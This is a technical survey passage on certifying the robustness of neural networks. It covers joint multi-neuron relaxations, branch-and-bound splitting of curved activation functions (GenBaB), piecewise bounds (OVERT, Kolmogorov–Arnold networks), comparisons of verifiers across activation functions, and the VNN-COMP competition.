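To measure the barrier's effect, the same researchers used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best envelope bounds for a range of ReLU networks. These bounds certified only slightly larger perturbations than an earlier, faster method did. The smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeded was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest one the faster method could certify. Part of this difference may come from the attack, which can miss the smallest harmful perturbation.

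In the network from the first section, the two chords limit h₁ + h₂, the sum of two ReLU outputs, to 3, although the true maximum is 2. This bound is loose because the chords have to hold for every combination of the pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ in [−2, 2], including z₁ = −2 with z₂ = 2. That combination would need x₂ = −2, which is outside the input range.

### Relaxing several neurons together

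A joint relaxation adds constraints that involve several neurons at once. For this network, the verifier can keep the chords' slopes and look for the smallest constant d such that

(h₁ − 0.5z₁) + (h₂ − 0.5z₂) ≤ d.

Each ReLU is either on or off, which gives four cases:

- If both are on, the left side is 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ = x₁.
- If only the first is on, it is 0.5z₁ − 0.5z₂ = x₂.
- If only the second is on, it is −x₂.
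- If both are off, it is −x₁.

None of these can exceed 1, so d = 1. The joint constraint gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, which is exact. It also proves the first section's claim that the sum stays below 2.5, which no choice of single lines could prove.

Joint constraints can help with curved functions too. If the two neurons compute z₁² and z₂² instead, their chords limit the sum to 4 + 4 = 8. But the sum equals 2x₁² + 2x₂², which never exceeds 4, so using this limit as a joint constraint halves the upper bound.

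The difficulty is finding such constraints in large networks. *PRIMA* (2021) divides each layer into small groups of neurons and does the following for each group:

1. It encloses the possible pre-activations in a region with limits on their sums and differences as well as on each one alone. In the example above, these limits exclude impossible combinations such as z₁ = −2 with z₂ = 2.
2. It splits the problem into lower-dimensional ones and computes a convex region that encloses the group's outputs.
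3. It combines the constraints from all the groups.

The method covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and other functions. Another approach encloses a curved function between functions with only two straight pieces, whose joint region is easier to bound.

Passing the barrier does not always require several neurons. The single-neuron relaxation in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, described earlier, also passes it.

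### Choosing which neurons to relax together

Joint constraints for every neuron can take too long to compute, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* adds them only for two or three neurons from one layer at a time. It uses a score to choose neurons whose loose lines seem to affect the output most. Two neurons need 4 combinations of signs, three need 20, and four would need 72. For each combination, the method finds a constant like d above by checking every case and keeping the loosest result.

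The researchers tested the method in the verifier Marabou on 344 robustness problems with MNIST networks, with a time limit of just under four hours per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Activation functions in the network | Problems | No joint constraints | Selected neurons | Nearly all neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
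| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The largest gain was on the leaky ReLU network labelled 8 × 100, where the number solved rose from 33 to 98. The method suits a leaky ReLU well because the function is exactly straight in each case the method checks. A sigmoid is still curved after splitting, so a gap remains in every case. The network with sigmoids also improved, but the network with sign and maximum functions did not.

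These networks differ in size and half of them mix several functions, so the results don't isolate the effect of activation shape. On the sixth network, verification with the full set of joint constraints solved all 36 problems but took 6,485 seconds on average, compared with 54 seconds for the 29 problems solved with selected neurons.

Joint constraints and adjustable slopes don't always work together. Kern and colleagues note that one existing method for building joint regions doesn't support slope adjustment.

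### The limit of joint relaxations

Relaxing a whole layer together still does not guarantee exact bounds. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with two ReLU outputs, u₁ and u₂. The possible pairs form a triangle where u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, plus two spikes along the axes that reach (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes

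|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

which is never less than 1 on these pairs. Any convex region that contains both spike tips also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the expression is 0. The verifier therefore can't prove a lower bound above 0, even with the best possible joint relaxation of each layer.

Mao and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large in other networks. Relaxing any fixed number of consecutive layers together does not remove the problem. The result also covers networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

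Joint relaxations are still more powerful than single-neuron ones. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which functions have at least one ReLU network that a relaxation can bound exactly. For one-input functions made of straight pieces, DeepPoly's lines are enough if the function is convex, and joint relaxations are always enough. With two inputs, single-neuron relaxations fail even for the maximum of two numbers. Mao and colleagues cite a proof that the ReLU's triangle can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this maximum, whereas a suitable joint relaxation can.

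Mao and colleagues also show two ways to make joint relaxations exact for ReLU networks. One is to rewrite the network with additional ReLUs that don't change its output. The other is to divide the input region into convex parts and bound each separately. This takes fewer parts with joint relaxations than with single-neuron ones.

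## Splitting the interval: how many pieces a curved function needs

Dividing a problem into parts also tightens ordinary single-neuron lines. If a verifier can't prove a property, it can cut one neuron's pre-activation interval [l, u] at a point p, draw new lines on [l, p] and on [p, u], and bound the network once for each part. The property holds if both bounds prove it. If either bound is still too loose, the verifier cuts again at the same neuron or another one. This procedure is called branch and bound.

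The previous section's network, x² − x on [−1, 1], shows the effect. With the least-area lower line, the bound was −1, although the true minimum is −0.25. Cut the interval at zero and use the midpoint tangent on each half:

- On [−1, 0], x² ≥ −x − 0.25, so x² − x ≥ −2x − 0.25, which is never below −0.25.
- On [0, 1], x² ≥ x − 0.25, so x² − x ≥ −0.25.

One cut makes the bound exact, without any adjustment of slopes.

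In this example, the neuron's pre-activation is the network's input, so each branch has a smaller input box. For a neuron deeper in the network, the set of inputs satisfying z ≤ p usually isn't a box, and back-substitution works only with boxes. Shi and colleagues handle this with a multiplier β ≥ 0. To bound an output y from below in that branch, the verifier bounds y + β(z − p) from below over the whole input box. The added term is never positive inside the branch, so the result is also a sound lower bound on y there. Outside the branch, the term is positive when β > 0, which makes inputs from the other branch less likely to lower the bound. The verifier adjusts β by gradient descent, along with the slopes.

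### What one cut gains

With constant curvature, the midpoint gap grows with the square of the interval's width, so halving the interval cuts the gap in each half to a quarter. The two halves together are as wide as the original interval, so their total enclosed area also falls to a quarter. For z² on [−1, 1], the gap drops from 1 to 0.25 and the area from 2 to 0.5. With n equal pieces, both fall by a factor of n² but never reach zero.

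Unlike a curved function, the ReLU can be bounded exactly after one cut, provided the cut is at its kink, z = 0, so that both pieces are straight. On [−1, 3], the least area between the bounds is 2 before any cut. Cutting at zero reduces it to 0, while cutting at the midpoint, z = 1, makes the right piece exact but leaves an area of 1 on [−1, 1].

### The number of pieces

Suppose every piece may have a gap of at most g. By the earlier curvature formula, a short piece of width w near the point x has a gap of about w²·|f″(x)|/8, so it can be up to √(8g/|f″(x)|) wide. Around x, each unit of length therefore needs √(|f″(x)|/(8g)) pieces. Adding these up over the interval gives

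N ≈ (1/√(8g)) · ∫ √|f″(x)| dx, taken from l to u.

For the sine on [0, 2π], |f″(x)| is |sin x|, and the integral of √|sin x| is 4.79. With g = 0.01, √(8g) is 0.283, so N is about 16.9. Laying out the pieces from left to right, each as long as the limit allows, takes 17 pieces.

The pieces are 0.28 wide near the peak at π/2, while the piece that contains the inflection point at π is 0.91 wide. If all the pieces had the same width, they would have to be narrow enough for the peaks, and 23 would be needed. The number of pieces grows with the inverse square root of the tolerance, so a tolerance 100 times smaller takes ten times as many pieces.

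Most activation functions become nearly straight far from zero, so the integral is finite over the whole real line. The number of pieces needed is therefore limited, however wide the pre-activation interval is.

| Function | Range | ∫ √\|f″\| dx | Estimated pieces for g = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid | whole line | 2.40 | 8.5 |
| GELU | whole line | 2.85 | 10.1 |
| Softplus | whole line | 3.14 | 11.1 |
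| Tanh | whole line | 3.39 | 12.0 |
| Sine | one period | 4.79 | 16.9 |

A sharper bend needs fewer pieces. For softplus with sharpness α, the integral over the whole line is π/√α. Raising α from 1 to 10 makes the peak curvature ten times higher but lowers the estimate from 11.1 pieces to 3.5, because the bend is confined to a much shorter stretch. As α grows further, the estimate falls towards zero, while the true count approaches two, the number ReLU needs. The estimate stops being meaningful there because it assumes that the curvature hardly changes within a piece.

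These counts are for a single neuron. Cutting ten neurons into 17 pieces each would create 17¹⁰, or about two trillion, subproblems. A verifier therefore makes one cut at a time, choosing the neurons where cuts seem to help most.

### Where to cut

The sine on [0, 4π] shows how much the position of the cuts matters. Without cuts, the gap is 2 and the least area is 8π, about 25.1.

| Cuts | Pieces | Total area |
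| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 25.1 |
| Three inflection points | 4 | 12.6 |
| First three turning points | 4 | 7.8 |
| Four equally spaced points | 5 | 5.7 |
| Four turning points | 5 | 3.3 |
| All inflection and turning points | 8 | 2.6 |

Cutting at the inflection points leaves four arches that each bend only one way, which makes the bounding lines easy to draw. But each arch bends most sharply in its middle, so the total area between the lines is still 4π. With the same number of pieces, the area depends on where the cuts are placed. Three cuts at turning points leave 38% less area than three cuts at inflection points, and with five pieces, cutting at turning points leaves 43% less than cutting at equal intervals.

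Splitting the interval at all seven points instead of only the three inflection points reduces the area from 12.6 to 2.6. Splitting at the four turning points alone achieves most of this reduction, giving an area of 3.3.

Turning points are good places to cut the sine because its second derivative is −sin x, so it bends most sharply where it turns. Cutting there puts the strongest curvature at the ends of the pieces, where it has almost no effect on the gap. Other functions may bend most sharply elsewhere. GELU turns at −0.752 but bends most at zero. On [−1, 3], the smallest possible area between its bounds is 2.31 without a cut, 0.75 with a cut at the midpoint, z = 1, and 0.33 with the best single cut, near z = 0.3.

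The midpoint isn't always such a poor choice. For the sine on [0, 2π], cutting at the midpoint leaves an area of 6.28, while the best single cut, near 1.3, leaves 5.97.

### GenBaB

Shi and colleagues built a verifier, GenBaB, that applies branch and bound to curved functions in general. It first bounds the whole network with ordinary lines and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise, it repeats these steps:

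1. Take a subproblem that is still unproved, and choose a neuron and a cutting point.
2. Create a subproblem for each side of the cut, with new lines for every function that the neuron feeds.
3. Bound the network on each side, and discard any subproblem whose bound proves the property.

The process ends when no subproblems remain or time runs out. GenBaB handles many subproblems at once on a GPU. To save time, it doesn't recompute the other neurons' pre-activation intervals after a cut, so the bounds on later layers can be looser than they would be otherwise.

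To choose a neuron, GenBaB estimates the bound that would result from cutting each candidate. Running a full back-substitution for each one would be too slow, so during the first pass GenBaB stores two linear expressions for every neuron it might cut. These bound the neuron's pre-activation directly in terms of the network's input. To score a cut, GenBaB draws the new lines for each side, works out how they change the output bound as an expression in that pre-activation, and substitutes the stored expression, skipping the layers between the neuron and the input. An older scoring rule, BaBSR, stops one layer before the candidate neuron and drops the remaining linear terms. It is fast, but its estimates are less accurate.

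GenBaB chooses the cutting point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides of the cut. The best point depends only on the function and the two ends of the interval, not on the image or the rest of the network, so GenBaB computes it in advance. For each interval with ends between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01, it tries possible cuts and stores the best in a table. During verification it looks up the nearest interval, and uses the midpoint if the table has no valid cut. For a function of one input, the table takes up 4 MB. Building it took 49 seconds for the sigmoid, 55 for tanh, 82 for GELU and 112 for the sine. For a function of two inputs, such as multiplication, the table needs a coarser grid with steps of 0.1 and still takes up 800 MB.

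### What the cuts gained in practice

Shi and colleagues tested each part of the method on 12 CIFAR-10 networks. They first removed the images that CROWN's basic lines could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept 100 of the remaining images per network. The time limit was 300 seconds per image. The table shows the total number of verified images for each activation function.

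| Activation (networks) | No cuts | Midpoint cuts, BaBSR scoring | Midpoint cuts, new scoring | Precomputed cuts, new scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid (4) | 126 | 138 | 193 | 196 |
| Tanh (2) | 31 | 42 | 58 | 59 |
| Sine (3) | 10 | 24 | 111 | 117 |
| GELU (3) | 104 | 157 | 169 | 186 |

The sine networks gained the most from cutting. On the smallest one, with four layers of 100 neurons, the number of verified images rose from 4 to 60. For the sine networks, choosing which neuron to cut mattered far more than choosing where to cut it. The new scoring of neurons added 87 images, while the precomputed cut points added only 6.

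On the GELU networks, the precomputed cuts added 17 images and the new scoring added 12. The gain from the precomputed cuts is consistent with the areas above, where moving the cut away from the midpoint helped GELU much more than the sine, although those areas came from only two intervals. On the largest GELU network, the new scoring verified 36 images, compared with 39 for BaBSR with midpoint cuts, and the precomputed cuts only made up the difference. The counts for different activation functions aren't directly comparable, because each network has its own set of hard images.

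Splitting helps less when the initial bounds are very loose. On the eight MNIST networks from the earlier comparison of CROWN and DeepPoly, GenBaB raised the number of verified images only from 553 to 585 out of 800, and on two of the networks it verified no additional images. Shi and colleagues suggest that the bounds on the remaining images were too loose for a limited number of splits to tighten enough, possibly because the networks weren't trained for robustness.

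Another of their tests compares cuts at ReLUs with cuts at curved functions. It used four vision transformers that contain ReLUs as well as products, quotients and exponentials. Without cuts, the verifier proved 22 images in total. Cutting only the ReLUs raised this to 235, and allowing cuts everywhere raised it to 242. Most of the gain therefore came from ReLU, the one function whose gap disappears after a single cut. The curved functions mattered more in a benchmark on power-grid control, which combines ReLU, sigmoid, sine, products and squares. With the same scoring rule, the verifier proved 21 of the 22 provable cases by cutting only ReLUs and all 22 by cutting everywhere, compared with 16 without cuts.

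### Keeping all the pieces at once

Branch and bound creates a separate subproblem for every piece. A verifier can instead put all the pieces into one problem, bounding the function above and below with chains of connected straight segments. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) does this for systems such as a pendulum that a neural network keeps upright. Most of the curved functions in these systems, such as the sine, come from the equations of motion rather than from the network, which usually has ReLUs.

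OVERT first divides a function at its inflection points, so that each stretch is either convex or concave. It then divides each stretch into n pieces and places the breakpoints to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. On one side of the curve, the segments are chords, and the best breakpoints satisfy

f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁).

The curve's slope at each breakpoint thus equals the slope of the chord between the two neighbouring breakpoints. On the other side, the segments are tangents that touch the curve at the midpoint of each piece and meet at the breakpoints. Sidrane and colleagues derive both conditions by setting the derivative of the area to zero. They don't prove that the result is always a minimum, but it was in the cases they checked. Badly placed chord breakpoints would loosen the bound, but it would still be sound.

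The chains also have to join up where the function changes from convex to concave. OVERT therefore makes the outermost tangents of each stretch touch the curve at the ends of the stretch, instead of at the midpoints of their pieces. In their example, tanh on [−π/2, π/2] with two pieces on each side of zero, the upper bound consists of

- two chords on the left, which meet at −0.767,
- two tangents on the right, at 0 and π/2, which meet at 0.794.

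The lower bound is its mirror image. Together they enclose an area of 0.21, compared with 0.85 for the best single pair of lines. Separate least-area lines on four pieces, with cuts at −0.767, 0 and 0.767, would enclose 0.14, so requiring the segments to join increases the area by about half. Joined segments let OVERT write each bound as one formula made of maxima and minima, which tools for ReLU networks can process.

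A solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear problems with some yes-or-no variables, then finds which segments apply. More segments require more of these variables, and in principle each added variable can double the work. But in the experiments, the solving time depended much more on the yes-or-no variables for the network's ReLUs than on those for the equations of motion, so Sidrane and colleagues could use enough segments to keep the relative error below 2%. They also got tight results on a controller with tanh neurons, but that controller had only one layer of 25 neurons. They don't expect the approach to scale as well for smooth activations.

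Later work in this line has moved towards branch and bound. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) still encodes its piecewise bounds as a mixed-integer program. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) starts from the same kind of bounds but covers each with a single line with an adjustable slope, and returns to the finer pieces only where the result is too loose. On a steered-vehicle benchmark, its program, CLIPPER, took 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 for the *Polyhedral Enclosures* program and 16,348 for OVERT's. CLIPPER reached this speed without optimising its cutting points, since it cuts at the midpoint of the interval or at the nearest existing breakpoint. It also runs on a graphics processor, which accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

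### Sharing a fixed number of pieces among neurons

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection has its own activation curve, which the network learns during training. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) reports bounds for networks, the largest of which has almost 2,800 of these curves. Building tables like GenBaB's for that network would take roughly two days, at about a minute per curve.

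Schwartz and colleagues replace each curve with a chain of chords plus an error term, and then bound the network with a mixed-integer program. To keep that program manageable, they fix the total number of pieces and look for the best way to share them out:

1. **A table for each curve.** For every number of pieces up to a limit, they find the breakpoints that make the largest error as small as possible. They use dynamic programming, which builds the best solution from the best solutions of smaller problems. The best chain of q pieces starting at a given point consists of a first chord and the best chain of q − 1 pieces from where that chord ends. The algorithm tries every grid point as the end of the first chord.
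2. **A weight for each curve.** An error e in one curve can change the network's output by at most S·e. The weight S comes from the network's weights and the steepest slopes of the curves in later layers. The total output error is at most the sum of these products.
3. **The allocation.** Choosing one row from each table, so that the weighted error is smallest and the total number of pieces stays within the budget, is a version of the knapsack problem. In its usual form, that problem asks which items to pack when the total weight is limited.

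Suppose two curves each have an error of 1/n² with n pieces, but the first has a weight of 10 and the second a weight of 1. With eight pieces in total, an equal split gives a weighted error of 10/16 + 1/16 = 0.69. Five pieces for the first curve and three for the second give 10/25 + 1/9 = 0.51. Moving one more piece to the first curve raises the sum to 0.53, because two pieces approximate the second curve too coarsely.

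Schwartz and colleagues compared this allocation with an equal one on 13 networks, using an average of five pieces per curve. When each input could vary by 0.01 either way, the optimised allocation gave narrower output bounds on ten networks, by up to 31%. The bounds were the same on one network because it has only one curve. They were 3% and 6% wider on the other two, although Schwartz and colleagues call the improvement consistent in their abstract. The optimised allocation can do worse because its weights are calculated as if every curve had its steepest slope everywhere and errors never cancelled.

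The bounds were often wide. Letting the inputs vary ten times as much widened them by less than half on every network, which suggests that most of the width came from the approximation rather than the inputs. For seven of the 13 networks, the equal allocation did no better than plain interval bounds. Five pieces per curve may be too few for these functions.

The dynamic programming measures errors only at grid points. The theory includes a correction for errors between them, but the program omits this correction because it was negligible in the cases that Schwartz and colleagues checked by hand. With 1,000 grid points per curve, the correction is probably tiny, but without it the reported bounds aren't strictly proven.

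The tables and the allocation depend on the network but not on the property, so a verifier can reuse them to check other properties of the same network. Preparing them took longer than verification on the smallest networks, but took negligible time on the larger ones. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that their method could also choose better cutting points for GenBaB, but they haven't tested this.

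## What experiments show across activation functions

Most of the gaps in the previous sections are for single neurons on intervals chosen for illustration. In a trained network, the weights determine how wide the intervals are and how much each gap affects the output. Kern and colleagues tested their verifier, SLiR, on networks with six activation functions. Neither the number of turning points nor the size of the gap on a fixed interval predicts their results on both datasets.

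### Six activation functions on two datasets

The MNIST networks have three hidden layers of 1,568, 784 and 256 neurons. The CIFAR-10 networks have four, with 2,048, 2,048, 1,024 and 256 neurons. Each activation function has one network per dataset. Kern and colleagues used 100 images per network and skipped those that the network misclassified. They then ran an attack called projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most favours a wrong answer. The number of images on which the attack failed is an upper limit on how many can be verified, because no sound verifier can prove robustness for an image with a counterexample.

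The table compares this ceiling with the number of images SLiR verified after adjusting its slopes. The functions are in order of their midpoint gap G on [−2, 2].

| Activation | G on [−2, 2] | MNIST, verified | Share of ceiling | CIFAR-10, verified | Share of ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LogLog | 0.138 | 32 of 85 | 38% | 28 of 39 | 72% |
| Swish | 0.762 | 76 of 86 | 88% | 23 of 61 | 38% |
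| Mish | 0.846 | 66 of 92 | 72% | 20 of 60 | 33% |
| GELU | 0.954 | 75 of 92 | 82% | 21 of 60 | 35% |
| AtanSq | 1.226 | 25 of 88 | 28% | 16 of 59 | 27% |
| LiSHT | 1.928 | 86 of 95 | 91% | 0 of 56 | 0% |

Taken alone, the CIFAR-10 results support the gap as an explanation. The share falls as the gap grows, except between Mish and GELU, which differ by one image. The rank correlation between gap and share is −0.94, where −1 would mean that a larger gap always goes with a smaller share.

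On MNIST the same correlation is +0.26. LiSHT has the largest gap and the highest share, while LogLog has by far the smallest gap and the second-lowest share. The choice of images is unlikely to explain such large differences, because the standard error for a share of 38% of 85 images is about 5 percentage points.

Turning points don't explain the results either, since LogLog has none but ranks second to last on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10. The number of inflection points can't explain them, because every function in the table except LogLog has two, yet their shares on MNIST range from 28% to 91%.

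The LogLog network that did well in verification on CIFAR-10 appears to be much less accurate than the GELU and Swish networks. Biktairov and Deshmukh report that their tool, SOL, verified 69% of the images that the LogLog network classified correctly, and Kern and colleagues list the same result as 27 images. Together, the two figures imply that the network classified only about 39 of the 100 images correctly. The corresponding figures for the GELU and Swish networks imply about 65 each. The LogLog network's ceiling is also 39, so the attack apparently failed on every image that the network classified correctly. The network may respond only weakly to its input, which would make it both less accurate and easier to verify.

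### Rescaled functions and trained weights

A gap on a fixed interval is also an unfair way to compare activation functions, because a network can rescale them. On [−2, 2], the sigmoid's gap is 0.055 and tanh's is 0.398, about seven times as large. But σ(z) = ½ + ½·tanh(z/2), so a few changes to the weights turn any sigmoid network into a tanh network that computes exactly the same outputs:

1. Halve the weights and the constant that feed each neuron.
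2. Halve the weights on its output.
3. Adjust the constants in the next layer to make up for the missing ½.

The sigmoid's interval [−2, 2] becomes [−1, 1] for tanh, where the gap is 0.109. The halved output weight reduces the gap's effect to 0.055, the same as for the sigmoid. Every sound bounding line for the sigmoid has a matching line for tanh, so the best possible bounds on the two networks are identical.

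In the test of exact tangency points described earlier, SLiR nevertheless verified 33 images for the sigmoid and 21 for tanh. The difference must come mainly from the trained weights, because shape gives neither function an advantage. The activation function may still affect the result indirectly by influencing the weights learned in training.

Swish and LiSHT are a similar pair, except that Swish also contains the linear term z/2, and adding a linear term never changes a gap. Their results were 88% and 91% on MNIST, but 38% and 0% on CIFAR-10, so curvature alone can't account for LiSHT's failure. The linear term may matter because it changes the slopes that carry a perturbation from one layer to the next. A LiSHT network can't reproduce this term by rescaling its weights and would need a direct connection around the activation function.

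### Bounding a function by its parts

The verifier itself can have a larger effect than any of these differences. Many comparisons include functions that the tool has no lines for, so it breaks them into simpler operations. The first section gave an example from Paulsen and Wang, in which the tool AutoLiRPA bounds Swish, x·σ(x), on [−1.5, 5.5]. The loss is easiest to see by following the calculation:

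1. **Bound the sigmoid.** Write s for σ(x). The lines are 0.11x + 0.35 ≤ s ≤ 0.22x + 0.51.
2. **Bound the product.** Treat x and s as unrelated numbers, with x between −1.5 and 5.5 and s between about 0.18 and 0.99. The McCormick bounds from the section on inflection points then give xs ≥ −1.5s + 0.18x + 0.27 and xs ≤ −1.5s + 0.99x + 1.485.
3. **Substitute the lines for s.** Its coefficient is negative in both bounds, so the lower bound takes the sigmoid's upper line and the upper bound takes its lower line. The results are −0.15x − 0.495 and 0.825x + 0.96.

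At the midpoint, x = 2, these lines are at −0.795 and 2.61, 3.41 apart. The best possible lines are at 1.756 and 2.602, 0.85 apart. Bounding Swish by its parts therefore encloses an area of 23.8, about four times the 5.9 between the best possible lines.

Almost all of the excess is below the curve. The lower bound in step 2 is exact when x = 5.5 and s = 0.18, but this combination never occurs, because the sigmoid is almost 1 at x = 5.5. For other values, the bound is too low by (x + 1.5)(s − 0.18), which is about 2.45 at the midpoint. Using the exact value of the sigmoid at the midpoint would raise the lower bound only from −0.795 to −0.69. The other McCormick lower bound, which uses the upper ends of the two ranges, gives the line 1.595x − 3.52. At the midpoint, this line is higher, at −0.33, but still far below 1.756.

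Decomposition can loosen bounds even when the function contains no product. LogLog, 1 − exp(−eˣ), applies one exponential to the result of another. On [−2, 2], the inner exponential, v = eˣ, ranges from 0.135 to 7.389. Suppose a verifier bounds eˣ and exp(−v) separately, using the least-area lines for each over its own interval. At x = 0, the combined bounds are 0.231 and 0.977, a gap of 0.746, compared with 0.138 when the verifier bounds the function as a whole. The lines for exp(−v) must cover a long range of v, most of which corresponds to a short stretch of x near the right end.

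### Verification rates with and without decomposition

In 2022, Paulsen and Wang measured the effect on whole networks by comparing AutoLiRPA's default lines with those of LinSyn, their tool for bounding an activation function as a whole. They tested image classifiers, and also LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) that classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the share of correctly classified inputs that each tool verified.

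| Network | AutoLiRPA | LinSyn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, Swish | 34% | 76% |
| MNIST, GELU | 1% | 72% |
| MNIST, LogLog | 0% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, LogLog | 59% | 69% |
| LSTM, sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 91% |
| LSTM, LogLog | 16% | 82% |

The first LSTM is a check on the explanation because it contains products such as σ(x)·tanh(y), in which x and y are separate variables. Treating the two factors as unrelated therefore loses little, and AutoLiRPA already has good linear bounds for the sigmoid and tanh. As expected, LinSyn gained nothing. On the LSTM with LogLog, for which AutoLiRPA had no ready-made linear bounds, LinSyn verified about five times as many inputs.

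GELU did worse than Swish under AutoLiRPA partly because of how Paulsen and Wang wrote it. They used the approximation

0.5x·(1 + tanh(√(2/π)·(x + 0.044715x³))),

in which x appears three times. A tool that works by parts has to bound a cube, a tanh and a product, and it loses some information at each step.

Later results come close to a before-and-after test, in which better lines raised GELU's result from about 1 verified MNIST image to 64 with no change in the function's shape. α-CROWN, which builds on AutoLiRPA, now has hand-written lines for GELU, and it verified the 64 images in Kern and colleagues' comparison before any adjustment of slopes. For Swish it verified 34, which matches AutoLiRPA's 34% in 2022. The networks appear to be the same, because LinSyn's results for both functions also agree between the two papers.

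The table shows how several tools did in the same comparison. Each cell gives the number of MNIST images verified, followed by the number of CIFAR-10 images.

| Activation | α-CROWN, starting lines | α-CROWN, adjusted | Example-guided | SLiR, starting lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AtanSq | 1, 0 | 3, 3 | 16, 14 | 18, 15 |
| GELU | 64, 11 | 70, 14 | 70, 19 | 72, 20 |
| LiSHT | 0, 0 | 9, 0 | 11, 0 | 81, 0 |
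| LogLog | failed | failed | not supported | 23, 26 |
| Mish | 0, 0 | 6, 1 | 28, 19 | 63, 19 |
| Swish | 34, 2 | 47, 5 | 74, 23 | 76, 23 |

A ranking of activation functions by ease of verification can reflect which ones a tool's developers have written bounding lines for. On MNIST, α-CROWN verifies 64 images for GELU networks and 34 for Swish networks. With SLiR's starting lines, Swish is slightly ahead, by 76 to 72. Mish and LiSHT networks do very poorly under α-CROWN but well under SLiR.

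Adjusting the slopes recovers only part of the loss. On the MNIST Swish network, α-CROWN verified 42 fewer images than SLiR before adjustment and 13 more images after it than before. Adjustment can improve the bounding lines for each operation, but the verifier still treats the operations separately.

Decomposition can also take longer. Every extra operation acts like another layer, and the running time of back-substitution grows with the square of the number of layers. On CIFAR-10, α-CROWN with its starting lines took 451 seconds for Mish, compared with 13 to 15 seconds for each of the other functions it could handle. When it adjusted the lines, it took 76,707 seconds for Mish, about four times as long as SLiR.

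### Where the tools agree

LinSyn, SOL and SLiR use different methods to find lines with a small area, but they get almost the same results. On the MNIST networks, LinSyn verified 72 images with GELU, 23 with LogLog and 76 with Swish. SLiR's starting lines gave the same counts, while SOL verified one more image with GELU, one more with LogLog and the same number with Swish. On CIFAR-10, the three tools differed by at most one image on each of these functions. SOL verified 24 images on the CIFAR-10 Swish network, one more than SLiR did after adjusting its lines.

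The tools' close agreement suggests that they have little left to gain from smaller areas. It also makes the differences between the networks more informative. For instance, LogLog's low count on MNIST can't be due to one tool's poor choice of lines, because three methods produced it. LiSHT's zero on CIFAR-10 has weaker support, because SLiR was the only one of the three tools tested on it.

The example-guided method is an exception. It prepares its lines in advance, with one rule for each group of similar intervals. A learned model predicts where a line should touch the curve, and the method raises the line far enough to be sound for every interval in the group. If an interval extends beyond [−10, 10], the method uses cruder bounds.

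On CIFAR-10, the method came within one image of the number verified with SLiR's starting lines for all five functions that it supports. On MNIST, it did not come that close for any of them, and it fell far behind on LiSHT (11 images against 81) and Mish (28 against 63). Wide pre-activation intervals in those two networks would explain the pattern, because the method would often have to use its cruder bounds. This fits the earlier suspicion that the MNIST intervals were wider. Kern and colleagues' examples for Mish also show that lines can be loose because groups are too broad or points of contact are badly predicted.

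The size of the perturbation matters too. Biktairov and Deshmukh used 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10. They also tried 2/255 and 4/255 on their CIFAR-10 networks, but the tools verified too few images for a proper analysis. The activation functions and weights were unchanged, so the wider input range alone caused the drop in verified images.

### The verification competition

The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares tools on many kinds of network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, which is built on α-CROWN, won again in July 2026. This verifier supports functions such as tanh, sigmoid and sine, and uses GenBaB to split their intervals.

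Not every competitor treats curved functions as well as it treats ReLU. The tool descriptions collected by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, show three levels of support:

- nnenum is designed for ReLU networks, and its team entered 12 of the 25 benchmarks.
- PyRAT also handles the sigmoid and softmax, but it guarantees an answer, given enough time, only for ReLU networks.
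- α,β-CROWN took part in every benchmark, including those with other nonlinear functions.

PyRAT's guarantee reflects a difference in shape, because splitting can remove a ReLU's gap completely but not a curved function's.

The scores can't show which activation functions are easier to verify. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. The organisers then scale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which is sensible for ranking tools but removes information about how hard each benchmark was. If the best tool solves 5 of 100 problems on a sine benchmark, it receives the same score as a tool that solves all 100 on a ReLU benchmark.

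The competition's main and extended tracks don't separate benchmarks by activation function either. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the others go into the extended track. In 2025, the extended track included both ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark with sigmoids and sines on which Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB, and the image classifier vggnet16, which the ReLU-only tool nnenum entered.

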